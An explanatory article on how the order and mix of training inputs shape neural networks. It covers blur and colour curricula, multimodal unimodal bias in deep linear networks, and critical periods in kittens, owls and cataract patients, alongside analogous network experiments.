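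A newborn can't follow the mixed schedule, because it sees only blurred images. But Katzhendler and Weinshall argue that mixed training is the fairer model of what a child who gains sight late experiences. Testing a network on blurred faces makes sense only if people with mature vision have to recognise such faces, for example at a distance, and a child who gains sight late sees distant faces too. Since the mixed network did best, the simulation no longer predicts a deficit for that child.

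A blurred start also gave no benefit when Katzhendler and Weinshall used shrunken images instead of blurred ones in the later training and the tests. This addresses a possible objection, that a distant face is small rather than blurred and so needs no wide receptive fields. The children's trouble with faces may still be real, but these results don't support the proposed explanation.

### Objects, colour and sound

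Early blur helps less with objects than with faces. *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha, 2025) reviews experiments in which networks were trained on blurred images and then on sharp ones. Networks that learned faces kept much of their tolerance for blur, while networks that learned objects lost most of it as the sharp images changed their features. This is probably because the coarse layout of a face still helps to identify it in a sharp image, whereas fine texture is often a better guide to an object.

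One method that gradually sharpened the training images raised accuracy on blurred objects from 0 to 32 percent. But Jinsi and colleagues point out that the benefit lasted only if blurred images stayed in the training data. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha acknowledge that, for recognizing objects, mixing levels of blur throughout training has worked better than following the developmental order from blurred to sharp.

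Jinsi and colleagues looked for a different benefit of early blur, better category learning. They trained networks on photographs from more than 500 everyday categories, such as dog, fish and truck. Some networks trained on images whose blur started at σ = 5 and faded over the first 50 epochs, while others trained only on sharp images. With greyscale images, the networks that started with blur became more accurate. Jinsi and colleagues then trained all the networks on a new set of sharp images, and those that had started with blur kept their advantage on both broad categories and narrower ones such as breeds of dog. Familiarity with blur probably doesn't explain this, because the new images were all sharp.

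Early blur made almost no difference with colour images. The colour networks were also more accurate than the greyscale ones, so a developer with colour photographs would do better to keep the colour than to remove it and stage the blur. Even the greyscale benefit became less apparent when Jinsi and colleagues adjusted the learning rate on a schedule, perhaps because the schedule had already made learning efficient. The greyscale condition resembles only the first months of infancy, since colour vision matures before acuity. The experiment also had no mixed or reversed condition, so it doesn't show whether the order mattered. The blur may have helped by adding variety to the training images.

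The evidence that order matters is stronger for colour. MIT News describes a 2024 study in which Sinha's group trained networks to recognise objects. A network that saw greyscale images and then colour ones did well on both, and coped with altered hues. A network trained only on colour did poorly when the colours were changed or removed. A third network saw colour first and greyscale second. It recognised greyscale images less well than the network that had started with them, even though networks usually do better on data they have seen recently. The researchers found that the greyscale-first network had learned to rely on brightness and changed little when colour was added. The colour-first network did change its approach when colour was removed, but not enough to do as well on greyscale images.

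Vogelsang and colleagues repeated this comparison in simulations in 2025. A network trained on greyscale images alone also did well on colour ones, so having to learn without colour may provide much of the benefit. Results for the colour-to-greyscale order varied greatly between training runs, which makes it a less dependable comparison. The simulations did not include a network trained on greyscale and colour images mixed together, and MIT News mentions none in the 2024 experiment. Such a network might have matched the staged one.

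There is less evidence on hearing. MIT News reports that Sinha's group used computational models in 2022 to study early exposure to low-frequency sounds, like those in the womb. Restricting early input to these sounds improved performance on tasks that require analysing sound over a longer period, such as recognising emotions. Similarly, a network that started with video blurred over time learned features spanning longer periods and kept them after the video became clear. The US National Eye Institute has suggested that premature babies might benefit from a period of muffled sound. Only a trial in babies could establish that, because better emotion recognition in a model is weak evidence about whether a few weeks of clear sound harm a child.

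### How much of the early learning survives

In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) combined blur with the loss of colour to investigate whether a newborn's poor vision could help explain the division between two types of cell in the mammalian visual system. Magnocellular cells respond to coarse patterns and rapid changes and are mostly insensitive to colour, while parvocellular cells handle fine detail and colour.

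The researchers trained one network on sharp colour images for 200 epochs, and another on blurred greyscale images for 100 epochs followed by sharp colour images for 100 more. Many first-layer units in the staged network ended up tuned to coarse patterns with little colour, like magnocellular cells, even after the second phase. The network trained only on sharp colour images had no such group. The remaining units in the staged network were more varied and only loosely resembled parvocellular cells.

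The staged network also relied more on shape. Vogelsang and colleagues tested this with pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People tend to go by the outline, and the staged network did so much more often than the standard one. Its preference for shape disappeared when the researchers removed the least colour-sensitive units in its first layer, which were less than a quarter of that layer. Removing the same number of the most colour-sensitive units had no comparable effect, so the magnocellular-like units seem to support the use of shape.

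But the main comparison was with standard training, which does not establish whether the order mattered. Vogelsang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on a mixture of blurred and sharp images also increased the use of shape, so that effect, at least, does not require stages. The staged network also needed more epochs to reach stable performance.

The match with human patients is also incomplete. People who gain sight late have trouble with tasks that combine information over a large area, such as judging the overall motion of a field of dots. But their ability to detect rapid changes withstands early blindness better than spatial vision does. They should be bad at this too if missing the initial period of poor input had damaged their magnocellular pathway.

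In the plasticity simulations, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha asked whether a learner could preserve its early features by becoming less adaptable with age, which they simulated by lowering the learning rate. Their networks learned 1,000 object categories over 100 epochs, using the same four orders as the 2018 face study, once with blur and once with greyscale. At a constant learning rate, the network trained on blurred and then sharp images did best across both kinds of image taken together. The reverse order had no such advantage, so order mattered among these four, although the researchers expected mixed training would have done better.

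Cutting the learning rate to a tenth or a hundredth halfway through training added at most 6 percentage points. The staged networks improved mainly on the blurred or greyscale images from the first half of training. Networks with other training orders also improved slightly, so part of the gain came from the general benefits of a lower rate rather than from preserving early features. The effect was even smaller in a second type of network.

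The first-layer units showed a clearer effect for colour than for blur. With the falling rate, 86 of 96 units stayed closer to greyscale tuning than the corresponding units in a network with a constant rate. For blur, only 57 of 96 stayed closer to coarse patterns, compared with about 48 expected by chance. Lowering the rate earlier or later, or sharpening the images gradually instead of all at once, made little difference.

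## Why can a network given two inputs at once learn only one?

Blur and colour change what arrives through a single stream. With two streams, learning can go wrong even when both inputs are good. In the standard example, Wang and colleagues trained two video networks on Kinetics and found that adding sound to the frames lowered accuracy, even though the joint network had more information and more weights.

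Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. A joint network has more weights, so it can memorise more of these quirks. Its streams also overfit at different speeds, so a training run of the right length for the frames may be too long for the sound.

To measure this, they compared a network at two points in training. Let ΔG be the fall in its loss on held-out clips between those points, and let ΔO be the growth in the gap between held-out loss and training loss. The overfitting-to-generalisation ratio is

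OGR = |ΔO / ΔG|

Suppose a sound network's training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.2 while its held-out loss falls from 2.1 to 1.7. The gap between the two losses grows from 0.1 to 0.5, so ΔO is 0.4. The held-out loss falls by 0.4, so ΔG is also 0.4 and the ratio ΔO/ΔG is 1. If a picture network has the same training losses but its held-out loss falls from 2.1 to 1.4, ΔO is 0.1, ΔG is 0.7 and the ratio is about 0.14.

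The remedy, Gradient-Blending, adds a separate classifier and loss for each stream to the joint ones, and trains the network on a weighted sum of all the losses. Each loss's weight is proportional to ΔG/ΔO², so in this example the picture loss would count 28 times as much as the sound loss. With such weights, the network given frames and sound beat the frames-only network by about two percentage points. The formula assumes that the losses overfit independently, which can only be roughly true when the sound and frames come from the same clips.

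The ratio shows that one stream is overfitting faster than another, but not why an encoder inside a joint network might learn almost nothing. A network simple enough to solve exactly helps explain this.

### Why a deep network learns strong features first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) studies deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no non-linear units, to explain why children learn broad categories before narrow ones.

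In the smallest case, the network multiplies its input *x* by a weight *c* and then by a weight *d*, so its output is ŷ = a·x, where a = cd. The strength *s* of a feature (not the sound input *s* from the earlier toy case) is the average of *y* times *x*, with *x* scaled to zero mean and unit variance. In larger networks, the strengths are the singular values of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, and each one links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It learns the distinction between animals and plants before the distinction between birds and fish because the first has a larger singular value.

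Saxe and colleagues derive the timing from the two weight updates. The gradient for each weight contains the other weight:

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)  and  τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

Here *t* counts epochs, and τ = 1/(Pη) for *P* training examples and learning rate η. If *c* and *d* start out equal, they stay equal, and their product follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor s − a is the part of the feature that the network has yet to learn. The factor *a* makes learning very slow at first, because a feature that hardly affects the output gets hardly any correction. As *a* grows, learning speeds up, until the remaining error runs out. Starting from a small value a₀, the solution is

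a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

To find when the feature reaches half of its final strength, set a = s/2 and solve for *t*:

t = τ · ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

With a₀ = 0.001, a feature of strength 2 is half learned after τ · ln(1999)/4, or about 1.9τ. A feature of strength 0.5 takes τ · ln(499), or about 6.2τ. When the strong feature is half learned, the weak one has grown only from 0.001 to about 0.007, a little over 1 percent of its final value. If training stopped at that point, the network would appear to have ignored the weak feature.

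Depth causes this difference. With a single layer of weights, the equation is τ db/dt = s − b, and every feature reaches half strength after about 0.7τ, however weak it is. Using more than one hidden layer changes the speed somewhat but keeps the long plateau and sudden rise.

The solution requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a small learning rate, and small starting weights that are about equal in each layer. The lack of correlation is the least realistic condition for sight and sound, since a barking dog is usually both seen and heard.

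### What the second stream has left to learn from

*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (Zhang, Latham and Saxe, 2024) extends the analysis to two streams that may be correlated. It focuses on the unimodal phase, the period of joint training when the network has learned to use one stream but not yet the other.

Suppose the clip-labelling network has two layers of weights for sound and two for pictures, and simply adds the results. Call the strengths s_A for sound and s_B for pictures, and let ρ be the correlation between the two inputs. With one number per stream, the equations become

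τ da_A/dt = 2a_A(s_A − a_A − ρ·a_B)
τ da_B/dt = 2a_B(s_B − a_B − ρ·a_A)

If the sound is stronger, a_A rises first and settles near s_A while a_B is still tiny. By then, the bracket in the second equation has shrunk from s_B to about s_B − ρ·s_A. The network already gets the information about the label that both streams carry from the sound, so the picture encoder can learn only from the rest.

The length of the unimodal phase follows from this. Early in learning, each stream's weight grows exponentially, so on a logarithmic scale it has to cover some fixed distance *D* from its starting value before it matters. The sound covers *D* at a speed of s_A. In that time, the picture covers a fraction s_B/s_A of its own distance, and it then has to cover the remainder at the reduced speed s_B − ρ·s_A. If t_A and t_B are the times at which the network learns the two streams, then

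t_B / t_A = 1 + (s_A − s_B) / (s_B − ρ·s_A)

This version applies when s_B is larger than ρ·s_A. For streams made up of many numbers, Zhang and colleagues replace the strengths with the sizes of the corresponding correlation matrices. With s_A = 2 and s_B = 0.5, as in the earlier example, even a modest correlation delays the picture a great deal:

| Correlation ρ | Strength left for the picture | t_B / t_A by the formula | Picture at half its final weight, if a₀ = 0.001 |
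|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.2τ |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 6 | about 8τ |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 16 | about 15τ |

The formula assumes extremely small starting weights, so its ratios are larger than those calculated from the times in the last column (the sound takes 1.9τ in every row).

At a correlation of 0.25, the network would never learn to use the picture. Ignoring it would be correct, because the picture would add nothing to what a linear network could predict from the sound. At 0.2, adding the picture lowers the final loss by only about 0.005, compared with 0.125 when the streams are uncorrelated. So when correlation causes the delay, the longest delays tend to affect streams that contribute little on the training data. An engineer might still want the network to learn the neglected stream, because it could later be the only one available, for instance if a microphone fails.

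More worryingly, an input's scale can affect which input the network learns first. The speed of early learning depends on an input's covariance with the label, which increases when the input is scaled up. Suppose a label has a variance of 1 and there are two uncorrelated inputs, a sound and a picture. The sound has a variance of 9 and a covariance of 1.5 with the label, so it can explain 1.5²/9, or 25 percent, of the label's variance. The picture has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so it can explain 64 percent. The network still learns the sound first, because 1.5 is larger than 0.8. Zhang and colleagues call this a superficial modality preference. Rescaling the inputs would fix this example, but in general the stream a network learns first need not be the more informative one.

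### Where the streams meet

The two-layer example keeps the streams apart until the output. If they share a hidden layer from the start, they also share the second weight *d*, which appears in the equations for both first weights. As the sound makes *d* larger, the picture's first weight also grows faster. The two first weights grow together from the beginning, in proportion to the strengths of their streams, and there is no unimodal phase.

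Deeper networks can join the streams somewhere in between. Let *L* be the total number of layers and L_f the layer at which the streams meet, and suppose that every layer starts with weights of size u₀. For L_f above 2, the waiting times grow roughly as

first stream: (1/u₀)^(L − 2)
further delay for the second stream: (1/u₀)^(L_f − 2)

A four-layer network with starting weights of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 units of time to learn the first stream. Learning the second takes on the order of 100 more if the streams meet in the last layer, but only about 10 more if they meet one layer earlier. Learning the first stream has already built up the layers after the meeting point, so the network only has to build up the second stream's own layers.

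Smaller starting weights make both waits longer. When the streams meet in the last layer, the ratio t_B/t_A stays the same. When they meet earlier, the first wait lengthens more than the second, so the unimodal phase takes up a smaller share of training. An experimenter could test the theory by changing the size of the starting weights, which should alter that share only if the streams meet before the last layer.

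Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in some non-linear networks, but they also built a task on which joining the streams late works better. One stream supplies a number and the other supplies two binary digits. The label is the number plus the exclusive-or of the digits, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Networks that joined the streams late learned the task, while networks that joined them early could fail to learn the exclusive-or. Separate layers seem to help when the streams need different kinds of processing, even though separating the streams lengthens the unimodal phase.

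### When the delay becomes permanent

With plenty of data, a deep linear network eventually reaches the best linear solution, so the unimodal phase always ends. It may not end if the network has more weights than the data can determine.

Suppose there are 100 training clips and the sound in each consists of 200 numbers. Unless the clips are unusually redundant, a linear network can find weights on the sound that reproduce all 100 labels exactly, even if the sound has little to do with them. If it does so before it begins to learn from the pictures, the error on every training clip is zero, so the gradient for the picture encoder is also zero and further training changes nothing. The network has memorised the training clips from their sound and will do badly on new ones. Zhang and colleagues show that a long unimodal phase can produce this kind of permanent bias and worsen performance on new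 data.

This connects their theory with the overfitting that Wang and colleagues measured. In a large network with limited data, overfitting on one stream can remove the error that the network needs to learn from another. The example also suggests that more training data would help in some cases where longer training would not. With 1,000 clips, the network could no longer memorise every label from the 200 sound numbers, and some error would usually remain for learning from the pictures.

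### When chance decides which stream a network learns

In the linear theory, the network learns the stronger stream first. Huang and colleagues proved that chance also matters in the non-linear networks they studied, which sometimes learn the weaker stream first.

Their artificial data has *K* classes, and each class has its own pattern in each of two streams. In each stream, an example is a weighted sum of a few of these patterns plus noise (a sparse-coding model). Usually the correct class's pattern has a large weight, and either stream is enough to identify the class. But with a small probability, μ₁ for the first stream and μ₂ for the second, the example is "insufficient" in that stream, meaning the correct pattern is so faint that patterns from other classes drown it out.

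In the network they analyse, each stream's encoder has a single layer, and the final layer is fixed. The encoders' units are smoothed versions of the common ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Their weights start at random. For a large enough number of classes, Huang and colleagues prove the following, with high probability:

- A network trained on one stream alone reaches zero training error. Its error rate on new examples is about μ₁ or μ₂, so almost all its mistakes are on insufficient examples.
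- A jointly trained network also reaches zero training error, but for each class it learns the pattern from only one of the streams.
- The joint network's error rate on new examples is about p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the first or second stream is the one it learns. They add up to almost 1.

The joint network's error rate is a weighted average of the two single-stream networks' error rates, so it can't be lower than the smaller of them. Suppose 1 percent of examples are insufficient in the first stream and 5 percent in the second, and the first stream has an 80 percent chance of prevailing. The joint network then fails on 1.8 percent of examples, compared with 1 percent for a network trained only on the first stream. A network that made full use of both streams would fail mainly when both were insufficient, or 0.05 percent of the time if the two kinds of failure were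 independent.

The split between the streams comes from the random starting weights. Let Γ measure how well an encoder's best-placed unit matches the pattern for some class. Early in training, each step changes it by roughly

Γ(new) = Γ + η·A·Γ^(q − 1)

where *A* is roughly constant and *q* is at least 3. With q = 3, growth is proportional to the square of Γ, so a small lead expands quickly. If one stream starts at 0.011 and the other at 0.010, the first reaches 1 when the second has only reached about 0.1. In a two-layer linear network, two equally strong features would have kept their original ratio of 1.1 to 1 during early growth. Once the leading stream has a strong response to the class, the loss begins to fall, and the other stream's match stays near its starting level until training is almost over.

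The network is more likely to learn the stream with the stronger signal, but Huang and colleagues prove that the weaker one still has some chance of being learned instead, even when the difference is extreme. Training the same network again from different random weights could therefore change which classes it learns from each stream.

They also trained real networks to classify items from images and text. A network trained on one stream alone beat the joint network. When they tested the joint network's image encoder on its own, its accuracy was zero on a few classes, such as "fabric" and "business", although a network trained only on images recognised some of those items.

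The theorem guarantees only that an encoder that has lost out has an error rate of at least 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. Huang and colleagues describe such an encoder as almost guessing at random, but random guessing gives an error rate of 1 − 1/*K*. With 100 classes, the guaranteed minimum is 1 percent, while guessing gives 99 percent. An encoder that failed completely on a single class would meet the bound.

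"Large enough" can also mean extremely large. In the version of the data that Huang and colleagues specify, the correct pattern in an insufficient example has a weight of about 1/K^0.05, and the competing patterns have weights of about one over some power of the logarithm of *K*. Even if that power is 1, the competing patterns are stronger only when *K* exceeds about 10³⁹. The proof covers other parameter choices too, but its result is for the limit of large *K* and can't be used to predict what a network with 400 classes will do.

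The proof also depends on the smoothed units, whose curved response near zero makes a small lead grow rapidly. With ordinary ReLU units and the same fixed final layer, a unit's growth would not depend on Γ in this way, and this step of the proof would not work. The data also contains no synergistic information, since each stream is normally enough by itself, so the theorem doesn't cover tasks such as matching a bark to the movement of a jaw.

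### When useful features and noise share a neuron

Both theories attribute the problem to the encoders. In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) instead attribute it to the layers after the streams are combined. They argue that a neuron there often responds to several unrelated features, including features from different streams.

A neuron might respond both to the movement of a dog's jaw and to wind noise on the recording. The network needs the jaw movement, so it keeps the neuron, along with its response to the wind. Adjusting the neuron's weight can't separate the two, because reducing the noise also reduces the response to the jaw. The noise offsets what the useful parts of the sound contribute, so the sound as a whole stops helping to lower the loss, and the network comes to rely on the picture.

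According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, networks share neurons in this way because gradient descent tends to change the weights in only a few independent directions at a time. Features from different streams therefore end up sharing neurons, even if the layer has room to keep them apart.

They also derive a minimum for the fraction of neurons that mix streams. If there are *m* streams and their encoders are all the same size, the minimum works out at

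m(m − 1)/m² = 1 − 1/m

That is a half for two streams and two thirds for three. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the fraction as growing with the square of the number of streams, but their formula gives that growth only if the total size of the encoders and the size of the smallest one stay fixed as streams are added. With encoders of equal size, the minimum rises more and more slowly towards 1.

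They tested the idea on hospital records, using networks that predict whether a patient will die or return to hospital. They compared the encoder that joint training had neglected with an identical encoder that also had its own loss. The neglected encoder's features were worse for the task, and the difference grew with the number of streams. This fits their explanation, but competition between encoders would produce a similar result.

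For more specific evidence, they gave the neglected stream extra weight to force the network to use it. As the weight increased, the number of independent directions in the combined representation fell sharply, to fewer than in a single-stream network. The drop did not occur when they used methods designed to separate the mixed features. In one of these methods, an encoder learns to produce features that a second network can't trace back to a particular stream. Using such encoders in an existing system raised its score for predicting deaths from 0.920 to 0.938, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

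Part of the proof assumes that every feature carries the same amount of unique information about the label, but Zhang and colleagues' unimodal phase takes its simplest form when one stream is stronger than the other. The two accounts may therefore apply to different networks, or to different stages of training in the same network. A developer who sees a neglected stream can't tell from that alone which mechanism caused it.

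The same is true of large models. *Tri-PvP* (2026) found that the early layers of two language models that also accept images and sound already contained information about a bias towards one stream. But probing a finished model shows where the bias can be detected and doesn't show how it arose in training.

### What the theory implies about staging

Huang and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps to explain why encoders trained in advance work so well, since a network with only one stream learns that stream's features properly. But they do not analyse what happens when someone connects two trained encoders and continues training, so these results do not fully support training each stream separately.

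In the two-stream equations, the order of connection matters a lot. With strengths of 2 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.2, the picture's weight takes about 15τ to reach half its final value in joint training. If the network first learns the sound alone and then receives the pictures, the picture's weight starts from 0.001 with a remaining strength of only 0.1, and it takes about 23τ after the connection to reach the same point. Staging in this order makes the problem worse because it removes the brief period of faster growth that the picture's weight gets in joint training before the sound takes over.

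If the pictures come first, the network learns them at their full strength of 0.5. When the sound arrives, its remaining strength is 1.9, and it reaches half its final weight in about 2τ. The network must then reduce the pictures' weight from 0.5 to about 0.1, because the sound now covers most of what the two share. This takes several more τ. With enough data, all three schedules reach the same final weights.

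With too little data, the network may not learn from both streams, even if the weaker one is connected first. If the pictures come first and the network can memorise the labels from them, no error will be left to drive learning from the sound once it is connected. The order then determines which stream the network memorises from.

The theory does not make staging necessary, because the model also allows other fixes. Rescaling the picture can make the strengths equal. Joining the streams earlier removes the unimodal phase in the linear case. A separate loss for the picture, similar to what Gradient-Blending uses, gives the picture's encoder a gradient that does not shrink as the network learns the sound.

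Another reason to be cautious about applying the mathematics to staged training is that, according to Saxe and colleagues, their solutions do not describe a network that already has substantial knowledge when learning begins. The toy calculation avoids this problem because each new stream has its own untrained weights and the older stream is a single number. In a real network, a new stream may have to pass through shared layers that have already adapted to another stream.

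## What is lost when an input is connected late?

In the linear equations, connecting a stream late delays learning but, given enough data, does not reduce final accuracy. Animals, people and ordinary non-linear networks, however, may never combine two streams properly if one is missing, degraded or out of step with the other early on, even after long exposure to normal input.

### Closed eyes and crossed eyes

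In 1963 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel described kittens that had grown up with one eyelid sewn shut. When the experimenters reopened the eye several months later, the kittens saw very badly through it, according to *Against cortical reorganisation*. The damage was in the brain. Most cells in a normal cat's primary visual cortex respond to either eye, according to *Neural circuits for binocular vision*. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* reports that in the deprived kittens, only 1 of 84 cells responded to the eye that had been closed. The same procedure had much less effect on an adult cat.

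According to *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens*, the risk from eye closure is low when a kitten's eyes open, at about a week old, and highest at 4 to 5 weeks. It becomes negligible at some point between 4 and 8 months. A few days of closure therefore do far more damage at five weeks than at one.

Much of the harm comes from competition between inputs. Kittens with both eyes covered suffer less than kittens with one eye covered. In 1972 R. W. Guillery closed one eye in kittens and damaged a small patch of the retina in the other. The kittens later learned to see with the closed eye, but only in the part of the scene that the damaged patch could no longer supply.

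The loss can sometimes be reversed. *Fast Recovery* reports that kittens' weak eyes regained acuity quickly after a brief period in total darkness, and that the recovery depended on the other eye. *Retinal and Optic Nerve Integrity Following Monocular Inactivation* describes the usual treatment in children, which is to cover or handicap the stronger eye early in life.

With a squint, each eye receives a good image, but the two images don't match because the eyes point in different directions. Kleinman and colleagues note that a squint present from birth can permanently destroy stereo vision if doctors correct it too late. Monkeys with squints have cortical cells that respond to one eye or the other but rarely to both. The squint removes only the synergistic information, the depth that comes from combining the two views. The loss is hard to notice because either eye alone is good enough for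 most everyday tasks.

### Owls and cats that have to learn what goes together

Barn owls find prey by sound, and they use sight to calibrate their sense of where sounds come from. Owls that grow up with misaligned sight and sound cannot locate prey properly. *Audiovisual spatial recalibration but not integration is shaped by early sensory experience* (Bruns, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which young owls wore prisms that shifted what they saw, and the owls shifted their sound maps to match. The owls then grew up with normal vision. When the experimenters refitted the prisms in adulthood, these owls adjusted like juveniles, which adults without early prism experience could not do. But they could do so only for the shift they had experienced when young, so the early mismatch had not made their brains more adaptable in general.

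The best evidence on sight and sound comes from cats, in the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure where touch and vision start out mixed in mice. *Multisensory Integration and Child Neurodevelopment* (Dionne-Dostie, Paquette and colleagues, 2015) reports that the first multisensory cells there appear about ten days after birth but take three months to combine inputs as they do in adults. A mature cell often responds much more strongly to a light and a sound from the same place at the same time than to either alone. *Experience Creates the Multisensory Transform in the Superior Colliculus* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) explains that cats that have never experienced sight and sound together lack this stronger response.

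Xu, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *The normal environment delays the development of multisensory integration*, tested whether later experience could produce multisensory integration. They kept cats in masking noise until the age of 6 months, then moved them to normal housing. Six months later, they began giving three of the cats weekly sessions, under anaesthetic, of lights and sounds paired in place and time. Two others stayed in normal housing without the sessions.

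| Experience | Multisensory cells that combined sight and sound |
|---|---|
| Normal upbringing | 77% |
| Masking noise for 6 months | 22% |
| Noise, then 6 months of normal housing | 35% |
| Noise, then up to 12 months of normal housing | 30% |
| The same, with weekly paired sessions in the last 6 months | 91% |

After a year of ordinary life, the cells were still well below normal, which meets the usual definition of critical-period damage. But the weekly sessions repaired the damage, and the cells also responded normally to lights and sounds that the sessions had not included. Xu and colleagues suggest that sights and sounds in ordinary surroundings occur together too irregularly for an adult brain to learn from, although a kitten's brain can. The experiment used few cats and measured cells rather than behaviour, but it suggests that a late learner may need more regular pairings than an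 early one, and that failure to recover under normal conditions doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

### What people recover after cataract surgery

Babies born with dense cataracts permanently lose some vision if treatment is late. According to *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients*, each extra week of deprivation in the first 3 to 4 months markedly lowers their later acuity. Timing can matter more than duration. *Plasticity of the Dorsal "Spatial" Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals* compares two groups on their ability to judge the overall motion of a pattern. People deprived from birth for 3 to 8 months were badly impaired, while those who saw normally at first but lost their sight between 8 and 57 months of age kept the ability.

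The ability to combine senses recovers unevenly. Bruns and colleagues tested 11 people who were born with cataracts and had surgery between the ages of 5 months and 33 years. The participants heard sounds while lights flashed in slightly different places. People with normal sight tend to hear such sounds as closer to the light, which is why a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy. The cataract group showed this effect as strongly as people with normal sight. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real difference, but the data were four times as probable if the groups were the same as if they differed.

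The groups differed after a block of trials in which the light and sound stayed the same distance apart. Everyone then misplaced sounds presented alone, as expected. Only the cataract group also misplaced lights presented alone, so their hearing had recalibrated their vision, which does not normally happen.

In other studies that Bruns and colleagues cite, people treated late for cataracts responded faster or better when simple signals reached two senses at once, and combined sight and touch to judge size. They also experienced the size-weight illusion, in which the larger of two equally heavy objects feels lighter. But they were worse at combining a voice with the sight of moving lips, and didn't make the usual associations between sounds and shapes. Their trouble with speech may come partly from poor acuity, which makes lips hard to read. Dionne-Dostie and colleagues describe people deprived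 of sight for part of their first two years who still had difficulty combining sight and sound as adults.

### A network with one blurred eye

Biologists usually explain critical periods by chemical changes that make the brain less adaptable with age. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar effect in artificial networks, which have no such chemistry. They trained networks to recognise objects in photographs 32 pixels across. To imitate a cataract, they blurred each image by shrinking it to 8 pixels across and enlarging it again. After some number of epochs on blurred images, every network trained for 160 epochs on clear ones.

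If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rate could be three times as high as normal. Blur introduced later in training did little or no harm. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels early on caused no lasting damage, so the harm seems to come from losing fine detail rather than from any change in the task. After prolonged blur, the network's first layer had only smooth filters and never learned to detect fine patterns.

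To investigate why, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly a network's answers depend on its weights, using the trace of the Fisher information matrix:

tr(F) = E‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²

Here p_w(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights *w* assigns to label *y* for image *x*. A high trace means that small changes in the weights would change the answers a lot. The trace rises steeply early in training and then falls, even as accuracy slowly improves. The harm done by blur follows the same curve. Networks that saw blurred images for 100 epochs came to rely on their last few layers, and their middle layers remained underdeveloped after the images became clear.

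Kleinman and colleagues extended this to two streams with their split-image network, which adds the outputs of its two pathways before passing them through shared layers. They blurred the right half of each photograph by the same method for the first *N* epochs, then trained the network on clear images for 180 more. The two halves are equally informative, so any lasting imbalance must come from the early blurring.

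To see which half each unit depends on, they hold one input fixed and vary the other. The source variance of unit *i* for input A is the variance of its output when A changes and B stays at *b*:

V_A = Var(output of unit *i* | B = b)

Swapping the roles of the two inputs gives V_B. Relative source variance (RSV) is the difference between the two as a share of their sum:

RSV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

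A value of 1 means the unit responds only to A, −1 means it responds only to B, and 0 means it responds equally to both. For example, if changing A gives a variance of 9 and changing B gives a variance of 1, the result is 0.8.

After normal training, most units in the last layer before the classifier had values near 0, meaning they responded about equally to both halves of the image. When the right half had been blurred for long enough, the units responded only to the left half, even after 180 epochs with the right half clear. Longer blur reduced final accuracy more, and deeper networks lost more accuracy than shallower ones. Accuracy was affected less than the balance between the halves, because the left half alone is often enough to identify the object.

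In another version, which Kleinman and colleagues compare to a squint, both halves were clear but at first came from different photographs. Each unit ended up responding to only one half. Accuracy fell less than it did with blur, because the network could still use each half separately.

A value near 0 doesn't prove that a unit encodes synergistic information, since a unit that adds a left feature to a right one would also score 0. It is more informative if every unit in the last layer responds to only one half, because the linear classifier after it can then only add up separate evidence from the two halves.

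They therefore used a task that depends more on combining the inputs. They trained a network based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, to name the action in a Kinetics video from two frames. Neither frame alone shows motion. During 20 of the 120 training epochs, the two frames came from unrelated videos. When this happened early in training, final accuracy fell by up to 20 percent.

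### How losing one source can hold back another

Kleinman and colleagues used a two-layer linear network to explain how one source can affect another. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated. As in the analysis by Saxe and colleagues, each pattern α in the matrix of input-output correlations links outputs u_α to inputs v_α with strength s_α. The network's overall weights at time *t* are

W(t) = Σ_α a_α(t) · u_α v_αᵀ

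where each a_α follows the slow-then-sudden learning curve derived earlier. Switching off an input removes a column from the matrix and changes all the patterns that the column belonged to.

Their example has eight sensors and five outputs. The third sensor has a correlation of 3 with outputs 1 and 5, and the eighth has a correlation of 1 with output 5 only. When every sensor is on, the strongest pattern has a strength of about 4.4. It is mostly the third sensor but includes the eighth, because both help to predict output 5. As the network learns this pattern, the eighth sensor gains nearly half its final weight. If the third sensor is off, the network has to learn the eighth separately, from a pattern with a strength of only 1.

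With a₀ = 0.001, the eighth sensor's weight reaches about 49 percent of its final value by 1.5τ if the third sensor is on, but only 2 percent if the third sensor is off. In a network with one layer of weights, the third sensor would make no difference. Here the sensors speed up each other's learning because they share a hidden layer, whereas in the earlier equations correlated streams competed.

The linear network recovers from this delay, but a non-linear network may settle into an arrangement from which small downhill steps don't lead to the best one. Kleinman and colleagues give this as the reason their image networks failed to recover, but they have no proof comparable to the linear analysis.

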